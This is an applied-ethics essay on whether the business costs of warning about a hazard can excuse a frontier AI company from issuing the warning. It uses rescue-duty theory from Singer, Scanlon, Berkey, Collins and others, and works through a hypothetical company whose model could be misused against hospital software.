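# Which costs can excuse an AI company from warning of a hazard

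## Easy rescue and the costs of giving a warning

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save others from serious harm when doing so costs the rescuer little. In the standard example, from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in even though he would muddy his clothes, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* observes that almost everyone who hears the example agrees.

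A frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable AI models, may be the first to learn that criminals can use one of its models to hurt people. It can often reduce the danger by warning those at risk. Writing the warning costs almost nothing, but customers may then leave, rivals may catch up, the share price may fall and injured people may sue. If those losses count as costs of the rescue, the rescue isn't easy, and the company has at least a partial excuse for keeping quiet.

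### What the rescue principles leave open

Singer used the pond to defend a general principle, which he stated in a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version holds that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". He meant without causing anything comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. The weaker version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only if we can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Singer was writing in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, and he thought even the weaker version required people in rich countries to give up far more than they did. He thought neither the distance to the victim nor the presence of other possible helpers made any difference to this duty.

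T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, is milder. It holds that if a person can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even a moderate sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. Scanlon also takes earlier rescues into account, so that small sacrifices don't add up without limit. The principle rests on his wider theory, contractualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that an act's wrongness depends on principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Testing a rescue principle therefore means comparing the rescuer's complaint about the sacrifice with the victim's complaint about not being rescued.

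Each of these principles contains a cost clause, a condition on what the rescuer has to give up, but the clauses give little detail. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, call Singer's weaker version his most obscure. They accept that selling your apartment to save a sick child is a significant sacrifice, but ask whether it is *morally* significant in a way that giving up $100 is not. If "morally significant" just means large enough to end the duty, it can't help anyone work out how large that is. Their own principle requires a bystander to bear moderate costs and ordinarily no more. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* sets no upper limit beyond the general understanding that the cost must be significantly less than the harm to the victim.

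Medical ethics has not settled how much a rescuer must sacrifice. According to Rulli and Millum's *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (2014), many bioethicists limit the duty to rescue to cases of minimal cost, yet many people think a man must push his expensive sports car into the path of a train to save a child on the tracks. Doctors already have a more than minimal duty to warn when a dangerous patient threatens someone. A psychiatrist must warn the people threatened, even though US doctors who breach confidentiality can face civil or criminal liability.

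Barry and Lawford-Smith note in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist* that philosophers have said much less about which costs count than about how much a rescuer must bear. They reject lost happiness as the measure, because a wealthy miser who agonises over a tiny donation hasn't thereby done his share. They prefer a list of objective costs (money, time, effort and physical sacrifice), each weighed by a shared understanding of how it should affect someone in that position. Giving away a fifth of one's income is onerous for a poor person but not particularly onerous for a very rich one. The list suits human beings, but a company that gives a warning loses mostly money, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars looks more like the rich donor than the poor one.

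### Demandingness and prerogatives

Limits on cost matter because of the demandingness objection, which holds that a supposed moral duty is mistaken if it requires too much of whoever must fulfil it. The usual target is consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone equally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, a consequentialist would have to die to save two strangers, and could never spend an evening watching television if volunteering at a food bank would do more good. Singer accepted that his own argument led in this direction, and took the result as a criticism of ordinary standards. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel considers a case in which Sally will die without one of Harry's kidneys, and Harry can live without it. He argues that people who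 think it too demanding to make Harry give up the kidney are looking only at Harry's loss, although Sally's is larger, so they must explain which costs get special weight and why. A company that calls a warning too costly must explain this too, since each person the hazard would kill stands to lose more than any shareholder.

One possible answer is that people have a prerogative, a moral permission to give their own life and projects extra weight and so decline some sacrifices that would do more good overall. Samuel Scheffler's influential 1982 version lets people multiply the weight of their own good up to some limit. He based the permission on human psychology. People can view the world impartially, but they also care disproportionately about their own projects because the projects are theirs. Other philosophers argue that our bodies, time and resources would hardly belong to us if we had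 to give them up whenever a stranger would benefit slightly more, or that a person who must always serve the general good is a mere means to it. The permission is also strictly personal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. You may save yourself rather than two strangers, but a bystander who can save either you or the two strangers must save the strangers. Philosophers developed these arguments for human beings, and extending them to a company, or to the managers who decide on its behalf, takes further argument.

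### Measuring a loss

Counting only a company's losses from a warning can make the cost seem too high when it isn't. Collins, in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, argues that the relevant cost is what remains after subtracting any gains. If a rescuer muddies her shoes and the child's parents thank her with money, the rescue may have cost her nothing overall. Likewise, a company that gives a warning may earn more trust from some customers and have fewer victims to compensate later.

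The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell has objected that gains in one part of life often can't make up for losses in another, so the gross loss is what matters. More political freedom, for instance, may not compensate someone for ruined health. Collins replies that some goods do offset one another even if others don't, so the net loss is what matters by default, but allows that a few losses, perhaps the death of a close relative, are so grave that no gain cancels them. Money avoids these difficulties, since a company can subtract its financial gains from its financial losses.

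A second apparent disagreement is over whether gains offset costs. Barry and Lawford-Smith describe a doctor who volunteers in disaster zones, enjoys the work more than a lucrative practice at home, and so loses nothing on balance. They say her time and effort surely still count towards her duty. But they are asking when someone has done enough, while Collins asks whether a cost is high enough to block the duty in the first place. A company looking for an excuse has to answer Collins's question, so it must subtract its gains from its costs.

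A loss also needs a baseline, the situation against which one measures it. It is tempting to use the company's position on the day before the warning. Collins instead treats the cost as an opportunity cost: the difference between how the rescuer fares if she acts and how she would have fared had she not. The two baselines come apart whenever things were going to change anyway. If the hazard will become public next month whatever the company does, many of the sales that it loses by warning today are sales that it was about to lose, and they aren't a cost of the warning. And since nobody knows in advance how things will turn out, each possible outcome has to be weighted by its probability. For a company this comes to

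cost of warning = expected value of the company if it stays silent − expected value if it warns.

Subtracting the expected cost of silence can greatly reduce the estimated cost of a warning. Suppose a company expects to pay $3 billion in legal claims if it warns. If it stays silent, there is an even chance that the hazard comes to light anyway and the company pays $4 billion. Silence then has an expected legal bill of $2 billion, so the warning adds only $1 billion, a third of the original $3 billion.

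Sobel notes an odd consequence of measuring costs this way. If penalties for doing nothing reduce the cost of doing the right thing, duties become less costly to fulfil in a society that watches its members closely and punishes them. In practice, a government can lower the net cost of warning about a hazard by raising the fine for concealing it.

### The losses a company may cite

A company defending its silence is likely to mention revenue first, because some customers will cancel and others will never sign up once they know about the hazard. It may also say that its lead over rivals will shrink if engineers have to leave the next model to repair the current one, or if the warning gives competitors useful information. A third concern is the risk of being sued, fined or prosecuted. Claimants can cite a published warning as evidence of what the company knew and when.

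The remaining candidate, lost shareholder returns, shouldn't be added to the other losses. Investors pay less for a share because they expect lower sales, a smaller lead and bigger legal bills, so the fall in the share price mostly reflects those same losses, and adding it would count the money twice. Markets can overreact, though, and then investors who sell at the bottom do lose something extra. Shareholder losses still deserve separate attention because they make people poorer who, unlike the company, have retirement savings and plans of their own.

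### The example company

In a hypothetical case, a company that develops frontier AI models is worth $200 billion, with 2 billion shares at $100 each. Its staff discover that attackers can use its model to disable hospital software. A warning from the company would prevent an expected 50 deaths.

The 50 deaths are an expected number. A one-in-twenty chance of an attack that kills 1,000 patients counts as 50 deaths, and so does an attack that is certain to kill 50. Collins argues that the calculation should also include harm to the people being rescued, as when a clumsy rescuer gives the child a concussion. A public warning could cause such harm, because it may alert some attackers along with the hospitals, and the 50 is what remains after subtracting it.

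By giving the warning, the company would lose $400 million in sales, $600 million from a smaller lead over its rivals, and $1 billion in expected legal liability. These amounts are relative to staying silent and exclude losses to outsiders.

| Loss | Amount | Per share | Per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $400 million | $0.20 | $8 million |
| Lost lead over rivals | $600 million | $0.30 | $12 million |
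| Expected legal liability | $1 billion | $0.50 | $20 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $1.00 | $40 million |

The total is 1 percent of the company's value. If investors price the loss correctly, each share falls from $100 to $99, and someone who owns 100 shares loses $100 out of $10,000. In the last column, the company gives up $40 million for each death it prevents if all three losses count, $8 million if only the lost sales count, and nothing if none of them counts.

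The example company plausibly owes at least the duty of easy rescue, even though nobody there will ever meet the patients. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* traces the duty to a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, while Singer thought distance irrelevant, but the company's duty probably doesn't depend on that dispute. Barry and Øverland restrict their moderate limit to bystanders who had no part in the child's plight, and say that someone who had pushed the child into the pond would have to bear a much higher cost. The company hasn't pushed anyone, but it is more than a bystander because it built the model that the attackers would use.

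How much of the $2 billion loss could excuse silence depends first on who bears it. A prerogative protects someone whose own life and projects are at stake. It isn't obvious that a company has a life or projects of its own. Its shareholders do, but they lose a dollar a share. Rulli and Millum, who have mainly government institutions in mind, suggest that an institution's duty is limited by fairness to the other people with claims on its resources, which would make the company's own interests irrelevant.

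Whether a loss counts as too great a sacrifice also depends on whether the loser was entitled to what is lost. A woman who repays a loan has less money than if she had kept it, but she can hardly complain that repayment is too great a sacrifice. Some of the example company's $400 million might likewise have come from customers who would never have bought the product had they known about the hazard. An opportunity-cost baseline includes those sales because it tracks what would have happened, whether or not it should have happened. But excluding them risks circularity, a problem Sobel describes in a more general form. If only the costs of optional acts count as demanding, one has to know whether the warning is optional before its cost can help decide whether the company must give it. So a claim that the company had no right to certain sales needs support other than the duty to warn.

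## The view that a company has no limit on sacrifice of its own

The philosophers Brian Berkey and Stephanie Collins argue that a company can never complain on its own behalf that a duty requires too great a sacrifice from it. If they are right, the example company can't excuse its silence by pointing to its own $2 billion loss, or even to the loss of its entire $200 billion value. The people behind the company may still lose things that matter, but then any excuse has to be based on their losses.

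### What makes a company a collective agent

A collective agent is an organisation that can make its own decisions and so can have duties. Collins sets out the conditions in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020). Members must commit, at least tacitly, to going along with the results of a shared decision procedure. The procedure must depend on what members do, such as voting or giving orders, but differ from the way any of them decides alone. Members must carry out at least some of the decisions, in actions that also count as the group's. Whoever runs the procedure must try to keep new decisions consistent with old ones. None of this has to be formal. Conversation, bargaining and office habits can be part of the procedure as much as board votes.

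A group of this kind can want something that none of its members wants. Collins imagines an art gallery whose curators each prefer a different kind of older art and settle on contemporary art as a compromise. Simple voting can produce a similar gap. Suppose the example company's policy is to warn whenever a hazard is real and hospitals could act on the warning, and its three directors hold these opinions:

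| | Is the hazard real? | Could hospitals act on a warning? | Should the company warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two factual questions and then applies its policy, the company gives the warning, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that group decisions can differ from their members' own decisions in this way. Collins holds that a group can have moral duties if its procedure can also take account of moral considerations.

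Berkey (2019) reports in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* that the mainstream view is now that firms can have obligations of their own, though he takes no side there. List has given the most systematic recent account, according to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), and he holds that firms, courts and states are literally agents. Sceptics such as Velasquez and Rönnegard deny that a company can be a moral agent. If they are right, the duty to warn belongs to the people who run the company, who do have lives and projects of their own.

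### Why members' complaints don't add up

In a 2019 article on collective obligations, Berkey argues against the convenient view that individuals don't have to give up very much to address poverty and climate change because these problems are so large that only collectives have a duty to solve them. As van Ackeren and Derpmann explain in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Demandingness in Practice* (2019), Berkey accepts that complaints about excessive demands carry weight, but argues that they are harder to make when the duty belongs to a collective. Someone must have the complaint, and that could be the members, with all their complaints added together, or the collective itself.

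According to Collins, Berkey rejects adding up the members' complaints because a collective doesn't experience anything. When a thousand people each have a mild headache, nobody has a terrible one. Similarly, the owner of 100 shares in the example company bears only $100 of its $2 billion loss. A single person who lost $2 billion might well complain of ruin, but nobody here loses that much.

One could ask whether any single member's complaint is strong enough by itself. Berkey thinks an individual's complaint will never be in proportion to the good that a collective can do. Collins objects that this assumes a controversial standard. Van Ackeren and Derpmann list three ways in which a demand might be excessive: it pushes someone's well-being below an absolute threshold, it imposes too large a loss, or its benefit is less than some set multiple of the cost. Berkey's reply works only if the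 size of the benefit affects whether a demand is excessive. If there is a floor below which morality may not push anyone, then an employee whom the warning would leave destitute has a complaint whether it saves 50 patients or 5,000. The shareholder who loses $100 would still be far above that floor.

Berkey denies that anyone can plausibly make the complaint on behalf of the collective itself. A company can lose money, but it doesn't experience the loss. He concludes that those who give collectives the job of solving large moral problems have no grounds for denying that the collectives must do whatever is best when everyone's interests count equally. Individuals then have at least a duty not to oppose what the collective does. In the example, that duty would forbid shareholders to campaign to keep the hazard secret.

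An impartial calculation still includes the $2 billion, at whatever weight it has in people's lives, but without the extra weight that a prerogative lets people give to their own losses. The $2 billion might save more than 50 lives if the company spent it on cheap medical care for poor people, so an impartial company might have to stay silent and spend the money that way. Berkey seems willing to accept such reasoning, since he argues in his sweatshop paper that firms should help the global poor in whatever way does the most good. But the argument would justify silence only if the company really was going to give the $2 billion away. It also leaves out the fact that the company, unlike a bystander, built the model.

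Refusing to add complaints together could also hurt the patients' case. A single patient's death obviously outweighs a single shareholder's $100. But if the 50 expected deaths are spread over 10 million hospital patients, each patient faces a five-in-a-million risk of death, which less obviously outweighs $100. Berkey's own conclusion avoids this difficulty, because judging what is impartially best involves adding up the harms on both sides. Anyone who uses his argument against shareholders but compares people only one by one would have to say whether a patient's complaint is about the risk or about the death.

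### Hardship for members

Collins reaches much the same conclusion as Berkey, but she puts more emphasis on a collective being an agent separate from its members. She begins with the proposal that a duty is too demanding for a collective exactly when it is too demanding for at least one member. Most people probably mean something like this when they call a demand on a small business unreasonable.

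Collins's first counterexample is an organisation whose only goal is justice. Pursuing it may be miserable for the staff, who also want evenings and holidays. But their exhausting work advances the organisation's only goal, so hardship for members doesn't by itself amount to hardship for the organisation. The staff's exhaustion might still cancel the duty, but only as harm to a third party. Collins compares this to a promise to a friend that would cause a stranger great suffering if you kept it. You may be free to break the promise, but not because keeping it would be too demanding for you.

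An employee's loss can look like an internal cost, though. An engineer who works through the weekend to prepare a warning is acting for the company, and she is also the one who loses the weekend. Collins answers with an idea from the philosopher Carol Rovane, who thinks that people who reason together as a group split their own lives into parts. The engineer in her role as an employee imposes the cost, and the engineer as a private person, who is outside the company, bears it. This is an odd way to describe someone losing her weekend, but the argument can probably do without it, because the weekend was hers however we describe her, and so is any complaint about losing it.

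Nor do members have to suffer hardship for a group to bear a cost. Suppose that no Swede cares whether foreigners can vote in Swedish elections, or about any personal cost of letting them. Sweden as a state could still have a settled preference for keeping its sense of political community, and extending the vote might damage that. If so, the change would be costly for Sweden but not for any Swede. Likewise, the example company loses the same $600 million from its smaller lead whether its engineers hate dropping the next model to repair the current one or find it a relief.

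A complaint that belonged to the company itself would therefore have to be that its own aims were frustrated. Collins focuses on what she calls permissible deep preferences. A preference is deep if the agent has held it for a long time, bases many other preferences on it, and considers it one of its most important. It is permissible if nothing else in morality counts against it. Worship might be such an aim for a church, and developing ever more capable models might be one for a frontier AI company.

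### Three defences of personal projects

Philosophers have several explanations of why morality may not override a person's deepest projects, and Collins tests whether three of them apply to collectives. She grants for the sake of argument that each works for human beings.

Garrett Cullity's explanation starts with the duty to help others. If I can put you in touch with a long-lost friend with little sacrifice, I ought to do it. But I could hardly have a duty to help you do something you weren't allowed to do, so you must be allowed to contact your friend, even though you could spend the time on famine relief. By the same reasoning, I may pursue similar projects of my own.

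Collins replies that we don't think anyone owes companies this sort of help with their projects. Technology companies sometimes have a legal duty to share code, and large firms have duties not to compete with small ones, but the benefit to society justifies these duties. An employer may also have to grant parental leave, but Cullity's argument only permits projects similar to those one must help with, and companies can't have children. The reply seems right for a frontier AI company. Nobody believes that a rival ought to help it finish its next model, even if helping would be easy. People sometimes feel they should support a struggling local bookshop, but usually for the sake of the owner or the readers who would miss it.

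Liam Murphy defends a limit on sacrifice on grounds of fairness, since people who do their share shouldn't have to give up their projects because others do nothing. Collins answers that treating oil companies fairly relative to one another could well mean requiring all of them to leave the oil business.

The defences that protect most directly against demands for sacrifice come from Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler. Williams wrote about ground projects, the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. Scheffler's prerogative rests on what he calls the personal point of view, from which each of us makes plans. Collins doesn't simply reply that companies have no feelings, because she thinks neither philosopher's argument depends on feelings. Williams even criticised utilitarianism for putting too much weight on producing good feelings. Both arguments concern what it is to be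 an agent, and companies are agents.

She objects that a company's aims come about in the wrong way. Founders design the company's decision procedure and impose it when they set the company up, while they are still outsiders, and all the company's later aims result from that procedure. Parents influence a child heavily, but they can't install a method of making decisions, and the child's convictions develop through a long interplay between the child and its surroundings. People therefore have fuller agency over their projects than companies do, so there is less reason to protect a company's projects from morality.

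One could reply that an agent with such a borrowed mind can't have duties, so companies would have none. Collins thinks an agent can have a duty as long as it is able to take that duty into account when deciding what to do. On this view, it doesn't matter that somebody else gave the agent this ability.

### Lack of experience and the origin of aims

Berkey and Collins agree that companies have no protected projects, but for different reasons. Berkey relies on the fact that companies experience nothing. Collins gives a weaker reason, based on how companies' aims are produced.

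If a woman's parents decided before she was born that she would be a violinist and drilled her from the age of three, her career is about as imposed as a human project can be. Yet few people would conclude that she must give it up sooner than a colleague who found the violin by herself. Collins says that parents can't impose the whole procedure by which someone's preferences arise, so the violinist isn't quite in a company's position. But that is a difference of degree, and at this point Collins concludes only that there is *weaker* reason to value a company's projects. A weaker reason could still support a small prerogative, but she goes on to treat a company's deep preferences as having no protection.

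Her argument about origins is also hard to reconcile with her later claim that companies can nearly always change their procedures and aims, given time. If that claim is right, a company that has spent 20 years rewriting its rules may have very little left of what its founders imposed, which makes it harder to say that its aims come from outside. Collins could answer that each new rule was made under an older one, all the way back to the founders. But a person's adult convictions can also be traced back to an upbringing that the person didn't choose.

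*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports an argument by Kendy Hess, another philosopher of collective agency, that corporate agents act from their own "actional springs", mechanisms of their own that respond to reasons. She infers that they act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. This undermines Collins's contrast between people and companies. It doesn't threaten Berkey's, because one can believe that a company's aims are entirely its own and still deny that frustrating them makes anything worse for anyone. Collins counts Hess herself among the philosophers who think that projects matter only when their bearer is conscious.

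The appeal to consciousness also faces a difficulty, because the size of a cost doesn't depend on how bad it feels, as Barry and Lawford-Smith's miser example showed. Someone who took a pill that made her indifferent to losing an arm would still lose a great deal by losing it. If costs don't have to be felt, it may seem unimportant that companies can't feel them. But Berkey's argument can allow that some losses are unfelt, provided that whoever bears them has a life that can go better or worse. The woman who took the pill has such a life, and it goes worse without the arm. Companies don't seem to have one, and Collins reports that almost all philosophers deny that collectives are conscious, or that it would matter if they were.

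Collins herself relies on consciousness in one place. Richard Chappell has proposed that morality asks too much when it requires too much willpower, and this might apply to companies as well as people. Collins answers that, for Chappell, exerting willpower has a distinctive feel, and so involves consciousness.

Someone could reject both reasons by holding that certain aims deserve protection whether or not they benefit a conscious being. Collins once left this possibility open in a 2016 paper with Holly Lawford-Smith, which treated the central aims of companies much like those of people.

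### Inability and third-party cost

Collins denies that a duty can be too demanding for a company, but she accepts that a company can have a good reason not to do something. It may be unable to do it, or unable to do it without imposing a third-party cost, which is a loss to someone other than the company. She counts the private losses of shareholders and employees as third-party costs, for the same reason that applied to the engineer's weekend.

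She holds that a collective is unable to do something when its constitution rules it out. She uses "constitution" to mean the form of the collective's decision procedure together with its fundamental ends, which are the ends it cannot help pursuing for some period. It needn't be a legal document. Suppose some friends set up a basketball team and make decisions by talking until everyone agrees. That procedure is the form, and playing basketball is the fundamental end. They could eventually agree to become a knitting circle, but the team can't have an obligation to knit blankets any sooner than it could make that change, because having an obligation implies being able to meet it. The delay is trivial for a few friends, but a large company or a state can take weeks, months or years to make such a change.

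Collins uses this to explain away three cases in which a demand on a collective seems excessive. One comes from Singer, who thinks that art galleries have no duty to donate their proceeds to poverty relief because "they were set up for a different purpose". Another is a small family-owned petrol station that could help the climate by selling sustainable energy. Its margins are slim, entering a new industry is expensive, and if it closed, another petrol station would soon take its place. The third is a state that would have to give foreigners a vote. She suggests that we think of these organisations as they are today and correctly see that they couldn't change within a month, but forget that the duties run over many years, during which they could. With the petrol station, we may also be thinking of what the family would lose, which is a third-party cost.

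Collins's main example of a company with fewer excuses than it seems to have is ExxonMobil. If its fundamental end were selling oil, it could never have a duty to stop. Collins suggests that its end may instead be supplying energy, with oil as one way of doing so, and she cites its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power. This evidence is fairly thin, because a company that adds solar power to its oil business shows that it can take on an aim, which is easier than giving one up. There also seems to be no agreed way to decide how broadly to describe a company's fundamental end, and a company looking for an excuse will choose a narrow description.

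Lasting inability should still be rare, because almost every decision procedure includes rules for changing the procedure. Collins mentions one exception, a constitution that gives an organisation's purpose as "including but not limited to" something. Read literally, this wording allows the organisation to add purposes but never to drop that one.

On this view, a company may have to sacrifice even its survival. Collins thinks the mafia ought to disband if it could do so through its own procedures. In his work on sweatshops, Berkey argues that highly profitable multinationals which benefit from global injustice must do as much as possible for the global poor, but only within the constraints of remaining competitive, because a firm that goes out of business can't employ or help anyone. The limit is there to keep the firm useful to others, so it gives little excuse for withholding a single warning.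 If the example company warned the hospitals and then collapsed, it would still have prevented the deaths. Its survival would matter only if the world needed it for something later, such as repairing the model. Losing 1 percent of its value wouldn't bring it near collapse anyway.

### Whether a charter or procedure can make a company unable to warn

The changes that Collins discusses can take years, while a warning takes days. This might seem to give a company its best excuse, because a company that would be able to act by next year is still unable to act this week. Collins agrees that morality can't require a collective to change its ways overnight.

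However, the excuse works only if giving a warning would require the company to become a different kind of organisation. The gallery and ExxonMobil would have to change in this way. The example company would have to contact some hospitals and publish a notice, which it can do with its existing staff and powers, and it would then carry on selling AI models.

A company's charter might say that its purpose is to make money for shareholders. Whatever the law then requires of managers, the charter would make a warning impossible in Collins's sense only if the company could never set profit aside, no matter what was at stake. A company that has ever knowingly spent money on something unprofitable because it was right has already set profit aside. A company that could never do so should hesitate to say so, because an organisation whose procedure can't take a patient's death into account isn't safe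 to leave in charge of anything dangerous. Collins says that when a constitution prevents a collective from doing what is needed, others may have a duty to change the constitution from outside, restrain the collective or, in the extreme case, end it.

Slow procedures are a more realistic obstacle. Suppose that only the full board can approve a public safety notice and that the company's rules require 30 days' notice of a board meeting. Suppose also that the 50 expected deaths would occur at an even rate over the next 100 days. A warning on day 30 would come too late for 15 patients but would still save 35. At most, the rule excuses the company for the first 15 deaths. It doesn't excuse even those if the directors can agree to meet sooner, or if the support staff who talk to hospitals every day about faults can tell them about this one. Collins counts such informal practices as part of a company's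 decision procedure, so what the company can do doesn't depend only on its written rules.

Companies may also say an action is impossible when it is only expensive or unfamiliar. A company whose contract forbids it to reveal security flaws can still reveal them and pay damages. A company that has never considered harm to outsiders when deciding what to publish can start doing so. Collins rejects the idea that a duty lapses because a collective doesn't expect it or doesn't usually think about it. She points out that we don't accept this excuse from individuals, such as a racist colleague who isn't in the habit of considering his obligation not to be racist.

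Even when a company truly can't give a warning, that may be its own fault. Collins holds that a collective that can't do something now still has a duty to do it if it can take steps now that would make it able to do it later, while doing it would still be worthwhile. Applied to the past, the same reasoning gives companies a duty to prepare. A year ago, the example company was selling a powerful model and could foresee that it would some day have to warn somebody, so it could have authorised its head of security to warn hospitals within 24 hours of confirming a hazard. If it can't give a warning this month, that may excuse its silence, but it is still responsible for having failed to prepare.

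Employees can still act when the company can't. Collins notes that members can sometimes step outside their roles to do what the collective can't do through its procedures. Her examples for the mafia include ratting and sabotage. An engineer at the example company could call the hospitals herself. She would probably be risking her job, and van Ackeren and Derpmann include risking one's job by whistleblowing among the demands whose limits no general principle settles. Unlike the company, she has a life of her own to protect, so she may have the excuse that Berkey and Collins deny to her employer.

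## The view that companies may protect their central aims

If a company is enough of an agent to have duties, perhaps those duties should have the same limits as other agents' duties. Collins once held this view. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2015, in print 2016), she and Lawford-Smith argue that being a group makes no difference in itself to how much morality can demand. That paper and more recent arguments that companies matter for their own sake give a company its best case for refusing some sacrifices.

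### Parity between companies and people

The "constitutive ends" that Collins and Lawford-Smith describe are much the same as the deep preferences in Collins's later paper. An oil company's constitutive ends might include searching for oil, and a person's might include raising children well or keeping up lifelong friendships. Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that if moral demands may not thwart such ends in a person, they may not thwart them in a collective either, as long as the ends are permissible.

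Two differences between companies and people seem to be reasons against treating their central aims alike. People create a company for a particular purpose, which suggests that morality can require less sacrifice of that purpose. But a company feels nothing when it loses its purpose, which suggests that morality can require more. Collins and Lawford-Smith answer that neither difference separates all groups from all individuals. Some people have no defining aims, and neither does a group in an identity crisis. Some people would feel nothing if they lost their aims, while a group's members would often feel the loss of the group's aims, as supporters would despair if their football club changed what it was for. The answer about feelings is weaker, because the supporters feel the despair, not the club. On Collins's later view, that despair would be a third-party cost.

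They also consider the worry that people control their aims and companies don't, so a person could be morally required to choose better aims but a company couldn't. They reply that people have less control over their aims than they like to think, and that companies have more, since some firms have moved entirely into new products. This reply supports parity between people and companies, but it also makes a company's aims look less worth protecting, because a company that can replace its central aim over a few board meetings loses less by doing so than a father would by giving up his children.

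By 2020 Collins no longer believed that such aims limit a company's duties, because of how companies come to have them. But her reasons are compatible with at least a small prerogative, so it's worth asking how far parity would excuse the example company.

How much this view excuses depends on what counts as thwarting an aim. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe a common thought that a church's or a corporation's duty to be environmentally friendly gives way if it is incompatible with the "full pursuit" of the organisation's aims. Taken literally, this would excuse almost anything, since any time or money spent on a rescue could have gone towards the aim. People don't get that much protection. A devoted father who misses his daughter's recital to pull a stranger out of a pond hasn't given up being a father, and he can't use the recital as an excuse for walking on. If companies are treated the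 same way as people, the example company may perhaps refuse to stop developing AI, but it may not refuse to move engineers temporarily from the next model to repair the current one, because it would still be a frontier AI company afterwards, with 99 percent of its value.

### Whether a company matters for its own sake

Parity leaves open why anyone should care if a company's aims fail. Silver (2019), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, offers a reason, which is that companies may merit moral consideration, meaning that we owe them something for their own sake. Almost everyone who writes about companies denies this, including philosophers who insist that companies are agents. Silver examines five accounts of what earns moral consideration and argues that, on each, anyone who accepts that companies are agents should also accept that they merit it.

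The account of moral status that companies can most easily satisfy comes from environmental ethics. Paul Taylor held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and even microorganisms. Companies can plainly do well or badly, and Silver argues that this is more than a summary of how their members are doing. A plan can be in a company's long-term interest even if, by the time it succeeds, every shareholder has sold, every employee has left and every customer is new. Kant's account requires practical reason, meaning the ability to deliberate and set one's own ends, and defenders of corporate agency already say that companies have it. On a third account, from Agnieszka Jaworska, anything that can care about things has full moral status. Caring normally involves emotions such as joy and grief, but Silver suggests that judgments of value could organise an agent's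 thoughts and plans in the same way. A company's values do guide whom it hires and where it invests.

The argument is harder to believe for the remaining accounts, which require the capacity for pleasure and pain, or consciousness more generally. Silver points out that companies have states that work rather like pleasure and pain, since they pursue success and react badly to failure, for example with layoffs. Many defenders of corporate agency can't easily dismiss the comparison, because they are functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role. But one can be a functionalist about decisions without being one about pain. Silver thinks that defenders of corporate agency also have good reasons to believe that companies are conscious. Some theories of action hold that acting voluntarily involves an experience of exerting oneself, and he finds it hard to imagine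 something that plans, reasons and cares about its projects without being conscious. He admits that this isn't proof, but says we can't easily rule out corporate consciousness, because companies are so unlike us that we might not suspect they were conscious even if they were.

Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, avoids the difficulty by denying that moral standing requires sentience. He bases moral standing on computational intelligence tied to preferences, which he thinks companies have. The example company's AI model might well meet that standard too.

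Other philosophers have treated such conclusions as a warning about corporate agency. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, describes the dilemma that scholars fear: if companies aren't moral agents, we can't blame them, and if they are, we have to give them rights. GISME's *Corporations and Voting*, from a Georgetown University institute, defends the claim that corporate moral agency would bring even a right to vote, which its author regards as a paradox. Sepinwall also notes that consciousness, which a company might need to have interests of its own, may be necessary for moral agency too. If so, anyone who says that a company's losses don't count because it isn't conscious may have to say that it has no duties. This wouldn't excuse silence, because the duty to warn would belong to the people who run the company.

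Even if Silver is right, moral consideration is much less than a prerogative to favour one's own interests. A sheep merits moral consideration, but nobody infers that it may weigh its own interests more heavily than a stranger's life. Silver's own conclusions about companies are modest. He thinks they may value things like secure assets and returns to shareholders, which the law already protects, and that their rights give them no licence to violate ours. To excuse its silence, a company would have to show that its interests count, as Silver claims, that they count for a lot, and that it may favour them as a person may, as the parity claim holds. Taylor's view, for one, doesn't imply that a company's interests count for a lot, since on that view even a rhododendron has a good of its own.

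### Dunfee's minimum for companies that can rescue

Business ethicists have tried to say in money how much a company must do. Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, wrote about the drug companies that held patents on AIDS treatments while millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa died without them. His rule covers a company with a "unique competency" to help in a catastrophe. As de los Reyes (2022), in *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, explains, this means that no other firm is better able to help and that hundreds of thousands of people are suffering severe injury, deprivation or death. Such a company must devote substantial resources to its best efforts to aid the victims. The least that it must spend is

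minimum = the largest of: its social spending last year, its five-year average, its industry's average, and the average for firms in its home country.

Social spending here means what companies already spend on voluntary social initiatives. Dunfee lets a company spend less when it is in serious financial trouble, and lets it keep funding other causes with an equally compelling rationale. He argues that the rule isn't radical because the cost is within a range the company has already accepted, and shareholders should have known about its policies when they bought their shares.

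Suppose the example company spent $30 million on social initiatives last year and averaged $20 million over five years, while its industry averages $50 million and firms in its country average $10 million. Dunfee's minimum would be $50 million. The warning costs $2 billion, forty times as much, so the company could easily excuse not warning if it could treat the minimum as the most revenue it had to give up.

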